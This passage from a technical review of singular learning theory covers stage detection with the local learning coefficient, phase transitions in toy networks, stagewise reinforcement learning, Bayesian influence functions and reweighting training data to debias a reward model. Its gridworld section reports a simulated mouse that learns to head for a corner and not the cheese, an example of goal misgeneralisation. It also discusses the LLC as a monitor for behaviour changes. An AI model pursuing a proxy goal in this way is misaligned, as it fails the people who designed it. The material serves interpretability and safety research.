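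The average loss was still falling as the network became less robust, so an ordinary training curve would not have revealed the change. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss, but the later two are not. Hessian-based measures did worse than the LLC here, missing three of the four boundaries. The LLC curve could not have shown that large inputs were the problem, which the researchers found by testing the network on them.

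The theory does not yet explain these stages. In the usual trade-off, a model becomes more complex as it becomes more accurate, which would make the LLC rise. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled on the needlessly complex solution to begin with. The explanation based on shrinking weights is also incomplete, because it strictly requires the weights to reach zero, and in a real network they only get close. Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem.

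*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* describes a similar simplification in a one-layer transformer that learned to sort lists of numbers. Its attention heads came to divide the range of numbers between them, which is simpler than covering overlapping ranges. This happened with or without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The regression network also became simpler without such a penalty.

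An alarm that triggers only when the LLC rises would miss stages of training in which it falls. In the language model, for example, the LLC fell during the stage when the previous-token heads started to form.

Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data. All five regression runs went through the same five stages with little variation. The five language models shared the first four stages, but in three of them the last stage split. The estimates are noisy late in training, so the extra boundaries may not be meaningful.

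### What makes a change a phase transition

The founding conjecture of 2023 was about Bayesian phase transitions, and neither transformer study tests it directly. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) does so in a much smaller network. The network takes six inputs, only one active at a time, compresses them into two numbers, and is trained to reconstruct all six from those two. (Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions to hold them.) In effect, the network assigns each input an arrow in a plane. In the solutions relevant here, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon, and inputs without a corner are not represented.

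Chen and colleagues derived the exact LLCs of some of these solutions. The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.0687, and the hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. The hexagon's LLC is 1.5 higher because the hexagon fixes one more arrow, which has two parameters, and one more bias. Each of these three parameters adds 0.5 to the LLC.

Given such values, the free energy formula predicts that the Bayesian posterior will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 training examples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior for datasets of different sizes, ten datasets per size, and found that the switch happened between 600 and 700 examples. Their method for classifying the samples became unreliable below about 400 examples, and they advise against reading much into the results in that range.

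They then trained the network with SGD. The loss fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". The plateaus matched the polygon solutions. In one set of runs, they started the network near a four-cornered solution to make the transitions easier to see. Some LLC estimates at very degenerate solutions were negative, though still in the right order.

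However, Chen and colleagues never saw SGD jump from the pentagon to the hexagon. They therefore distinguish Bayesian phase transitions, which happen as the dataset grows, from dynamical transitions, in which training moves from one plateau to another. They propose the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", that every dynamical transition has a corresponding Bayesian one. The reverse need not hold, since SGD may have no easy route between the two solutions. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for all the transitions they saw in training except two, for which it was inconclusive.

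The distinction helps with the objection that calling a jump in skill a phase transition adds nothing, since almost any skill plotted over training gives an S-shaped curve. Some jumps come from the choice of score. If a model gets credit only for an answer that is exactly right, its score can jump while the probability it gives to the right answer rises smoothly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this explanation for some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in internal representations. They also describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads changed gradually and only their combined effect was abrupt.

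SLT can answer the objection because it defines a Bayesian phase transition exactly, and an S-shaped curve doesn't automatically meet that definition. Chen and colleagues used samples from the posterior to check whether the polygon network met it. Nobody did the same for the transformer stages. Hoogland and colleagues say that the general connection between Bayesian transitions and stages in deep learning "remains to be understood", so "stage" is a safer term than "phase transition" for what they found.

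### An agent that learns to find cheese

In reinforcement learning, an agent is rewarded for the results of its actions in an environment. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a policy's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the free energy formula with regret in place of loss. The proof requires conditions that hold, for example, when the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. The paper uses the formula to predict that training should move in steps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. This prediction assumes that results about Bayesian learning carry over to SGD, which is still an assumption for ordinary training too.

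They tested the prediction on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 cells. In the main experiment the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly. Training went through three phases:

1. The mouse moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the top-left corner by a shortest path, passing through the cheese if it can.
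3. It goes straight to the cheese.

Across 25 runs, the mean LLC estimate was 28 (standard deviation 6) in the first phase, 126 (47) in the second and 329 (85) in the third. At each transition, the regret fell sharply as the LLC rose. For these runs, Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that most often produced two transitions. With some other settings, the agent skipped the second phase.

The second phase is a small example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues something that only correlated with the intended goal during training. Elliott and colleagues point out that stopping training there would have produced a mouse that went to the corner, although its designer wanted it to seek cheese.

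The January 2026 version of the paper tests whether the LLC can reveal a change in policy that the reward does not show. Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC using only states on which the different policies have the same regret, and the estimate still showed the transitions. For example, if the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that heads for corners and a mouse that heads for cheese both do perfectly. An evaluator who had only those episodes could not have told the two apart by their scores, but could have seen from the LLC that something had changed. This is the best evidence in any of these studies for the hope behind the whole programme. It needs some caution, because the regret over all states also showed both transitions plainly, so the LLC did not reveal anything that a broader test would have missed, and because the results section of the November revision no longer includes the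 experiment.

The revision does report another change that is not visible in the reward. In every run, the LLC drifted down during the third phase while the policy and the regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to SGD moving towards simpler representations of the same policy. The drop would be a false alarm for someone monitoring an agent for changes in behaviour.

### Stages found after the fact

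In most of these cases the researchers already knew what to look for. Olsson and colleagues had described the induction circuit two years before Hoogland and colleagues found it in a model built to the same design. Chen and colleagues had worked out the polygons mathematically. Elliott and colleagues defined their phases by what the mouse did, using a measure of distance between policies, and then looked at the LLC. The shrinking weights in the regression network are a better candidate for a discovery, because the LLC's sharp fall there needed explaining. The researchers also used the LLC to identify the final stages of both transformers, but could not say what, if anything, had formed in them.

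Barez and colleagues similarly call the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective", because researchers detect transitions and match them to known events only after training. They write that nobody has yet shown they can predict a transition before it occurs. They make the same criticism of nearly all the evidence that internal changes can give early warning of behaviour.

The closest thing to a counterexample is the switch from pentagon to hexagon, which a theoretical calculation placed near where sampling found it. But this switch occurred in the Bayesian posterior of a toy network whose solutions the researchers already knew, rather than during training. In the gridworld experiment, the theory correctly predicted that the LLC would rise at transitions, but not when they would happen. Elliott and colleagues also found regularities in the timing. For example, the less the agent discounted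 later rewards, the longer it took to reach the second phase, if it reached it at all. Someone might use this pattern to forecast a new run, but the forecast would be based on the run's settings, not on an LLC measurement.

Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power, according to Barez and colleagues. Researchers can also divide a training run into stages without knowing what to look for by using other methods. One method groups training examples whose losses fall together, and another fits a statistical model with hidden states to ordinary training metrics. Hoogland and colleagues compared the local learning coefficient (LLC) only with the loss and the Hessian, so it is unclear whether the LLC detects anything that these two methods would miss.

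Testing stage detection during training would also require a different procedure. Hoogland and colleagues fit their smooth curve to the whole run, so the position of a boundary at step 6,500 depends partly on later checkpoints. A researcher watching a run in progress would have only the earlier ones, and would have to decide whether a flattening curve was a real plateau or noise. A plateau might still be a useful warning that a stage is ending, although it would not show what the next stage will involve. In the language model, the plateau at step 8,500 came before most of the induction heads' growth, so a researcher who recognised it promptly would have had time to look more closely.

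Another limit is that the networks are small. The largest transformer in these studies, the language model, has about 3.4 million parameters, roughly 1/300 as many as a billion-parameter model. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as learning to use context, to produce a plateau in the LLC of a whole network. A dangerous capability that depended on a few components of a large model might never show up in the LLC curve.

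## Tracing behaviour to training data

An LLC curve can show that a network changed between two checkpoints, but not which training data caused the change or which behaviour it affected. In 2025 researchers at Timaeus and the University of Melbourne began to estimate how a chosen property of a network would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. They use the same kind of samples used to estimate the LLC, drawn by SGLD around a checkpoint.

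The chosen property, called an observable, can be any quantity computed from the parameters, such as the loss on a set of test questions. A susceptibility is the rate at which the observable's posterior average changes as the data are slightly reweighted. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material magnetises in a magnetic field.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) justify the change by arguing that averages of many different observables should capture more of the localized posterior's shape than the LLC, which is a single average. For instance, two networks with the same LLC could respond quite differently to extra computer code in their training data.

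### From a covariance to a response

Move a small share h of the weight in the training data onto one example. The loss surface changes, the posterior changes with it, and the average of the observable φ moves. The susceptibility χ is

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell - L\right]$$

Here ℓ is the loss on the chosen example and L is the average loss over the training data, so ℓ − L is the example's excess loss. The covariance, taken over posterior samples, measures whether the observable and the excess loss rise and fall together. The second equality lets researchers predict the response from samples of the original posterior, without retraining the network.

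Suppose four samples have observable values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the example's excess loss at those samples is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The averages are 2.5 and 0.25. The products of each sample's two deviations from these averages are 0.225, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.225, and their mean is 0.125. The susceptibility is the negative of this mean, −0.125, so upweighting the example lowers the observable.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains that giving an example extra weight makes the samples where its loss is high less probable. Each sample's weight is multiplied by exp(−nβh(ℓ − L)). If nβh is 1 and four samples have ℓ − L values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their weights become about 0.905, 0.819, 0.741 and 0.670. The average of the observable then falls from 2.5 to about 2.375, which matches the prediction. If the observable had taken the values 2, 3, 3 and 2, its covariance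 with the example's loss would have been zero, and the same reweighting would have left the average almost unchanged.

When the observable is a loss, a negative susceptibility means that giving the example more weight should improve performance. The prediction holds only for small changes in the data. It describes how a Bayesian posterior would respond, so applying it to a network retrained with SGD requires the same unproven step as the free energy formula.

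### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

Statisticians developed another way to answer such questions in the 1970s. A classical influence function estimates how the trained parameters would shift if an example had more weight, and then how that shift would alter the observable:

$$\mathrm{IF} = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell$$

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. The inverse of the Hessian H converts this pull into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions where the loss curves steeply and large in directions where it is nearly flat. The gradient ∇φ converts that change into a change in the observable.

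In a singular model, some directions have no curvature, so the conversion divides by zero. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. The result then depends on the constant: a pull of 1 along a flat direction moves the parameters by 100 if the constant is 0.01, but by 10 if it is 0.1. The Hessian is also large, with about 4 trillion entries for a network with 2 million parameters.

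*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a covariance over samples near the checkpoint. The Bayesian influence of one example on another is minus the covariance of their losses. This is a susceptibility with the other example's loss as the observable, except that the extra weight is added to the dataset instead of taken from the other examples, so L drops out.

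The Bayesian influence function is well defined even when the loss surface is degenerate or the checkpoint is not a minimum, but it still depends on an arbitrary constant. Kreer and colleagues show that, to leading order, their local influence function equals the damped classical one, with the localization strength γ as the damping constant. They acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to choose γ or the inverse temperature β, although both help define what is being measured.

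### How well it predicts retraining

Their tests mainly compare the Bayesian method with EK-FAC, an approximation to the classical influence function. EK-FAC treats each layer of a network separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, which take little compute to invert. It works only for linear and convolutional layers, whereas the Bayesian method works for any differentiable network.

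Kreer and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings:

| Setting | Prediction of retraining | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 image classifier, 2 million parameters | About level | EK-FAC about 5 times faster |
| Pythia-14M language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia | EK-FAC 0.221, Bayesian 0.110 | No comparison reported |
| Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters | No retraining test | Bayesian about 100 times faster on the largest |

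For the image test, they trained 100 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They used each method's scores to predict those networks' losses on 10,000 test images. The result is a rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, so a perfect method would score 1 and a useless one about 0. The Bayesian method did slightly better when the pool of training images was small and slightly worse, within the margin of error, when it was large. Both methods beat two cheaper ones, TRAK and GradSim. (GradSim just multiplies the gradients of two examples and ignores curvature.)

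Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with five random seeds. The two methods had similar scores for any one seed, but the scores varied substantially between seeds. They suggest that either the score is unreliable or both kinds of influence function miss the true effect of individual examples. The design may also have contributed, because they computed the influences on a network trained for eight passes through the data but retrained the other networks for only one.

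In the language test, Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 14 million parameters 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 text sequences. Even GradSim scored 0.198, well above the Bayesian method's 0.110. The standard deviations are large, between 0.109 and 0.125, but the Bayesian method's score was already the best from a wide search over sampler settings. Without retrained models to compare against, a user could not have known which settings to pick. They blame immature sampling practice and expect to close the gap. For now, their claim to match the state of the art in predicting retraining holds for the small image classifier but not for the language model.

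The Bayesian method's speed advantage on large models also depends on how many sequences and queries are compared. The scaling test measured the influence of 400 text sequences on 18 queries, using 2,000 posterior draws. EK-FAC first had to fit its approximation on a million text samples, and for the largest model the result took up 41 GiB of disk space. It needs this fit only once, however many queries follow. The Bayesian method needs no such fit, but it requires the loss of every training example and query at every draw. With 2,000 draws, screening a million sequences would take two billion loss evaluations. The method therefore suits close study of a few hundred examples, especially at the token level, because one run gives the influence of every token on every other.

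At that level, the results on the 2.8-billion-parameter model look sensible. The method linked "She" to the French "elle", "3" to "three", and "objectives" to "goals". It did much worse on a query more relevant to safety, a passage in which an AI assistant describes its objective function and denies having ulterior motives. Neither method found training passages that a person could readily interpret as sources of that answer. The Bayesian method's top-ranked passages mostly shared surface features with the query, such as full stops and forms of the word "service". Kreer and colleagues point out that the model was fairly small and that they searched only 400 passages.

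The method's developers ran the retraining tests themselves and left out some recent competing methods that they describe, including TrackStar and ASTRA. TrackStar can search a full pretraining dataset of 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, but it needs up to 87 terabytes of storage for a dataset of that kind. ASTRA refines EK-FAC's result with hundreds of extra steps per query.

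In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) criticise all methods that attribute behaviour to training data after training. Most gradient-based methods assume a convex objective and a training run that has converged, and neither assumption holds for language models. Repeating a training run also produces a different model, so a score can mix the effect of an example with chance differences between runs. The Bayesian method doesn't assume convergence, but the objection about chance still applies because its samples stay close to one checkpoint and don't show how a fresh run would have turned out. Results in the image test varied between seeds, as one would expect if this objection were right.

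Ley and colleagues instead change the architecture so that the network makes each prediction from a small set of learned prototypes. Training ties each prototype to a group of similar training examples. Their models, which had 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, either beat ordinary models on average accuracy or came within 2.5 percentage points of them. They report attribution about 500 times faster than existing methods at equal memory. Developers must build such a model from the start to get the full benefit, whereas they can apply influence functions to an existing model.

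### Influence that changes during training

Kreer and colleagues also found that the two methods can disagree about whether training data helps or harms. For a photograph of a lemon, the Bayesian method rated pictures of oranges as helpful and EK-FAC rated them as harmful. The researchers suggest that both could be right, because oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder for the network to tell one fruit from another.

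*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar idea over the course of training. It argues that an example can help at one stage and do harm at another, so an influence score computed only at the end is incomplete.

Their argument starts with a posterior divided between an old solution and a new one. The covariance between two examples' losses then has two parts. One is the average covariance within each solution, and the other comes from the difference between the solutions:

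$$p(1-p)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

Here p is the probability of the new solution, and Δ_i and Δ_j are the changes in the two examples' average losses between the solutions. If the losses fall by 0.4 and 0.5, this term is 0.05 when the solutions are equally probable, 0.018 when p is 0.9 and about 0.002 when p is 0.99. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, with the highest peaks for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. If one loss falls while the other rises, the term changes sign and the examples count as harmful to each other.

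This calculation assumes that the samples cover both solutions, but SGLD samples stay near one checkpoint and may never reach the other. The calculation therefore gives a reason to look for peaks but doesn't guarantee that they will appear.

Lee and colleagues first looked for the peaks in a small linear network that learns the features of eight living things. Such a network is known to learn broad distinctions first, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early on, the dog example helps the network learn about sparrows, since both are animals. Later, when it is separating mammals from birds, the dog example makes its predictions about sparrows worse. The influence peaks when the network begins to make each new distinction.

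Lee and colleagues then retrained the network with one example removed and compared the losses throughout training. The pattern was similar to the one they had predicted from the covariances. In another test, they removed an example only for short periods, and removal did the most damage during the stage when the example's estimated influence peaked. This is good evidence that the timing is real, at least in a network this simple. However, they chose the sampler settings for their main comparison by how well the results matched retraining. They also found the same pattern with a mathematical derivation and with damped classical influence functions, so the finding doesn't depend on the Bayesian method.

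The finding is a problem for methods such as TracIn and SOURCE, which add up an example's effect over the whole of training. If an example lowers the loss on another example by 0.3 early on and raises it by 0.3 later, its total effect is zero, although it mattered at both stages. Lee and colleagues accept that such a total may still correctly estimate the cumulative effect.

For language models, they used public Pythia checkpoints and sorted tokens into classes such as opening brackets, closing brackets, word endings and repeated sequences. Opening and closing delimiters helped each other very early in training, but this soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. Among tokens that continue a repeated sequence, mutual influence began to grow around step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then declined. Tigges and colleagues had already found in 2024 that the induction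 circuit in Pythia models follows much the same course.

Lee and colleagues also gave extra weight to repeated sequences while training a small language model from scratch. This sped up the formation of the induction circuit significantly more when they did it just as the circuit began to form than when they did it earlier. A developer could use a result like this to decide when to change the training data, but would have to know the relevant class of data in advance.

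### Looking for structure inside language models

An influence function relates one example to another but doesn't show what happens inside the network. To study individual components, such as attention heads, researchers choose an observable for each one. They freeze all the other weights at their trained values, vary only that component's weights, and record how much the loss rises. The posterior average of this observable is, up to a constant factor, an LLC for that component, which they call a refined LLC. The observable's susceptibility to a particular token shows how the component would respond if that token had more weight in training.

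Researchers collect these values in a table with a row for each component and a column for each token in its context. They use singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra method, to split the table into simpler patterns. Each pattern pairs a group of tokens with a group of components that respond to them. Researchers can read the tokens to guess what the components do.

Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced this approach in *Structural Inference* (2025). According to Wang and Murfet, in a language model with 3 million parameters, the second-strongest pattern linked repeated sequences in the text to the heads of the induction circuit. The method therefore found both the circuit and the kind of text it handles. The circuit was already known, so this result only tests the method. It is still a more informative test than a plateau in an LLC curve, because it identifies particular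 heads and tokens.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), by George Wang and others, is a better candidate for a discovery. It follows susceptibilities through training and describes a structure called the "spacing fin". Wang and Murfet credit the study with discovering it, and Lee and colleagues list space-counting among the abilities whose emergence this line of research has traced. Wang and Murfet later stunted the fin by changing the training data, which shows that it responds predictably to data but doesn't establish which computation it reflects. Establishing that would require identifying the weights involved and showing how altering them affects the model's output.

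In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Andrew Gordon and colleagues study clusters of susceptibilities in language models. They also show theoretically that the susceptibility to any change in the data is, up to a constant, the average of the per-token values over the new data. For example, if three equally common tokens in a new dataset have susceptibilities of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the susceptibility to the dataset is 0.1, up to that constant. A researcher who has measured the individual tokens can therefore predict the response to many mixtures of them without sampling again.

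Such clusters and patterns are easy to overinterpret. Tokens may be grouped together because they are similar as text, regardless of what the network does with them. A cluster that matches a known circuit is reassuring but adds nothing new, and one that matches nothing known could be a discovery or an artefact of the sampler. Only a further experiment can distinguish these cases, and this group has most often retrained the network on altered data.

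### Tests on physical systems and a reward model

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) made a prediction about training data and checked it by retraining. Their first network, a transformer with about 15 million parameters, learned to generate patterns on a 16-by-16 grid of cells. Each cell was filled with probability h, and the training data mixed values of h from 0.35 to 0.6. The data included only grids that percolate, meaning that a connected path of filled cells runs from bottom to top.

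The susceptibility of the whole loss was not very informative, because it changed sign near the average h and faded as the network adjusted to the full range, which would happen with almost any mixture of data. Hitchcock and colleagues then isolated the part from critical cells, which are cells that must be filled, given those already generated, for a path to remain possible. This part was larger at low values of h throughout training. They inferred that sparse grids are better for learning to make connected paths.

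The researchers tested the inference by retraining the network on data weighted towards low or high values of h. They gave each network the bottom half of a grid, let it complete the rest, and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. As predicted, networks trained on sparser grids learned faster and those trained on denser grids more slowly. The researchers didn't know this in advance, although a physicist might have guessed it, since a sparse grid has fewer alternative routes, which makes each cell on a path matter more.

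A measure that takes much less computation gave nearly the same answer. The researchers multiplied the gradient of the loss at each value of h by the gradient of the loss on critical cells. The product put the values of h in a consistent order throughout training, but it changed sign twice while the network was learning and separated the values less clearly. The loss alone and the size of its gradient were of little help.

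Each susceptibility estimate, for one checkpoint and one value of h, processed nearly twice as much data as the whole training run. An estimate used 12 chains of 10,240 steps, with 256 grids per step, or about 31 million grids, while training the network took about 17 million. At this scale, a researcher who wanted only the best value of h could have trained several networks and compared them with less compute than the full set of measurements required.

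The second network, with 433,000 parameters, predicts the motion of 64 particles that fall and collide in a box. These data have no built-in setting like h, so Hitchcock and colleagues created one by giving more weight to states with larger total collision forces. They restricted the observable to the attention heads, the only parts of the network that pass information between particles. The susceptibility was positive early in training, meaning that more collisions would have raised the loss. It turned negative just as the network's error on colliding particles fell rapidly.

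The error on colliding particles had already shown the change directly, and the measurement confirmed it. The measurement also provided evidence that the attention heads contribute to the new skill. The susceptibility for the whole network stayed flat, so the researchers would have missed the change if they hadn't known which component to examine. They point out that trying many observables takes little extra compute once the posterior samples exist, so a wrong first guess matters less. They didn't systematically test whether the results hold under different sampler settings.

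The application described here that is closest to a safety problem concerns a reward model, a network that scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Wang and colleagues reweighted its training data to remove a bias towards long and heavily formatted answers, but its performance on one set of safety questions then collapsed. They used susceptibilities to trace most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs, and an ablation experiment confirmed this.

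## Changing what a model learns by reweighting its data

A susceptibility predicts how a model would respond to a small change in its training data. Patterning works backwards from a desired change in the model. Researchers calculate which training examples should count for more or less to produce that change, then train again on the reweighted data. Wang and Murfet introduced the method in January 2026 with experiments on very small models. In September, Wang and colleagues, by then at an organisation called Resolution, tried it on a reward model with 9 billion parameters.

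### From a target to a weight for each example

The calculation starts from a matrix of susceptibilities, χ, with a row for each observable and a column for each training example. If s lists the changes to the examples' weights, the observables shift roughly in proportion to χs. Patterning starts from the desired shift, dμ, and solves for s:

$$s = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu, \qquad \chi^{\dagger} = \chi^{\top}(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}$$

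The matrix χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many reweightings would reach the same target. The pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squared changes.

Suppose a benchmark has an Easy part and a Hard part, and the observables are the losses on each. Three training examples have susceptibilities (1, 0, 1) for the Easy loss and (0, 1, 1) for the Hard loss. The target is (+1, −1), meaning a higher Easy loss and a lower Hard loss. A higher Easy loss can be desirable if the model does well on the Easy part for the wrong reason. The matrix χχᵀ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and its inverse leaves (+1, −1) unchanged. Multiplying by χᵀ gives s = (+1, −1, 0).

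The first example gains weight because it raises only the Easy loss, the second loses weight because it raises only the Hard loss, and the third keeps its weight because it moves both together. The changes (+2, 0, −1) would reach the same target, but their squares add up to 5 instead of 2.

Each example's final weight is 1 + αs, where α sets the strength of the intervention. With α at 0.5, the three weights are 1.5, 0.5 and 1. With α at 2, they are 3, −1 and 1, and the negative weight needs special treatment.

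The inversion can also magnify errors. If the data move the observables only a tenth as strongly in some direction, the data weights must change ten times as much to produce the same shift, which also amplifies sampling noise in that direction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pseudo-inverse of an estimated matrix need not be close to the pseudo-inverse of the true matrix. A small stabilising term would help, but they did not test it.

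### Steering small models

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter language model from the work on training stages. Earlier analysis had paired this circuit with repeated sequences in the text, so the formula reduced to changing the weight of tokens that score strongly on that pattern. They gave those tokens 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight and trained four models at each setting.

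The researchers measured success with standard tests for previous-token heads and induction heads. At weight 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. They formed sooner at weights 2 and 4, and the models at weight 4 often had three induction heads, compared with one or two in ordinary models. Removing the repeated sequences also changed how the heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

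The prediction was correct but easy to make, because training that gives no credit for continuing repeated sequences is unlikely to produce a circuit for continuing them. Anyone who knew what induction heads do could have picked similar tokens by hand, and Wang and Murfet do not compare their weights with such a selection. In side experiments on the spacing fin, they did edit the data by hand. They stunted the fin by collapsing runs of spaces, and grew a similar one for closing curly brackets by replacing about half of those brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets.

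Another experiment used strings of brackets. Li and colleagues had trained small transformers in 2025 to judge whether the brackets in a string nest properly. The training data left out strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in an invalid order. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned. A network that checks nesting rejects them and scores near 1, while one that counts accepts them and scores near 0.

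Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the free energy formula favours the solution with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's. They measured susceptibilities on 1,024 strings in 30 of the existing networks, then compared the three networks that most clearly checked nesting with the three that most clearly counted.

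Strings that would be valid without two extra closing brackets at the end stood out as hard for the nesting solution. Certain strings with bracket counts that differed by two stood out as hard for the counting solution. The researchers generated 18,000 to 19,000 strings of each kind, swapped several copies in for ordinary invalid strings, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data:

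| Training data | Mean score on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

All 100 networks that trained on extra "almost nested" strings learned to count. Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so Wang and Murfet used patterning to change how the networks generalised without showing them any example on which the rules disagree.

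The evidence for the explanation was weaker than the evidence for the result. The "almost equal" strings were expected to raise the LLC of the counting solutions. Instead, the LLC fell for all the solutions, but it fell most for the nesting solutions, which still shifted the balance toward nesting, as intended. Wang and Murfet suspect that the change to the data was too large for a linear approximation.

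They also ranked strings by the difference between the two susceptibilities instead of using the exact weights from the pseudo-inverse. This ranking matches the exact answer only if the two rows of the matrix are uncorrelated and equally large. They then inspected the most extreme strings and wrote rules to generate more like them. The method also required networks that had already learned each rule, and telling those networks apart required the omitted strings. A developer who had those strings could add them to the training data instead.

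### A reward model that prefers long answers

Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer labelled as better. If the model scores the better answer 1 point higher, the loss is about 0.31, and if it scores it 1 point lower, about 1.31. In open preference datasets, the longer answer is labelled as better 56 to 63% of the time, and reward models learn a strong preference for length from this mild imbalance.

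Wang and colleagues started from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open model from Google, and trained it as a reward model on 74,508 pairs from a public dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2. They measured its bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. RM-Bench has every correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. It sorts the comparisons into three splits:

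- **Easy:** the correct answer has the richer style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect answer has the richer style.

The ordinary reward model scored 42.4% on Hard, worse than guessing.

The observables were the losses on these splits. With three observables, the researchers set the target at +2 for Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard, after trying a range of targets and strengths. With fifteen, they treated each split separately in five categories, dividing the safety prompts into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. They retrained with each set of weights using five random seeds:

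| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Change | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |
| Change | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |

A gentler setting with three observables raised the Hard score by 9.2 points and lowered the Easy score by 6.8. It barely changed the score on RewardBench 2 (−0.2), a separate benchmark not used to compute the susceptibilities. The standard error of both Hard gains is 1.2 points.

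Wang and colleagues swapped labels as well as reweighting the data. Their formula gave negative weights to 5.3% of the pairs with three observables and 18.1% with fifteen. They swapped the labels on those pairs, so with fifteen observables they trained the model to prefer the rejected answer in about 13,500 pairs. Swapping a label is not equivalent to using a negative weight. If the model already scores the originally preferred answer 2 points higher, the swap's training effect is about 7.4 times as strong as the formula specifies. The researchers call the swap a heuristic and are still looking for a principled treatment.

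### What the gain on Hard is worth

With three observables, the Hard score rises by almost exactly as much as the Easy score falls. A similar pattern would appear if a reward model stopped adding a bonus for style to its judgement of the content. The Easy score would fall, the Hard score would rise, and the Normal score would stay the same because the bonuses cancel there. The results therefore suggest that the model became less biased, but not that it became better at judging content. Its Normal score fell slightly, although the target specified a lower loss there.

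The Hard score alone can't show whether a debiasing method worked, because reversing the bias also raises it. In an extreme example from *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers from a reward model's internal activations. The model's Hard score rose from 47.3 to 81.5, but its Easy score fell from 88.9 to 20.8 and its overall score fell to 52.1, close to chance.

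The gap between Easy and Hard is more informative, since a model that ignored style would have almost none. Patterning cut the gap from 45.2 points to 17.0 with three observables and to 29.4 with fifteen. The results varied widely between subjects. With three observables, chat gained 36.0 points on Hard and ended with nearly equal Easy and Hard scores, while code gained 0.3 and stayed as biased as before.

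In the fifteen-observable result, Hard gained nearly twice what Easy lost, so the change was more than an even trade between them. But Wang and colleagues used all the same RM-Bench comparisons to set the target and to compute the score. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their targets and strengths, so they had no held-out test.

Weights based on only three averages over thousands of comparisons can't fit individual benchmark items very closely. The version with fifteen averages can fit them more closely, and it did better on the benchmark that defined its target but three times as badly on the other benchmark. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but the swapped labels might too. Computing the weights from half of the prompts and scoring on the other half would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

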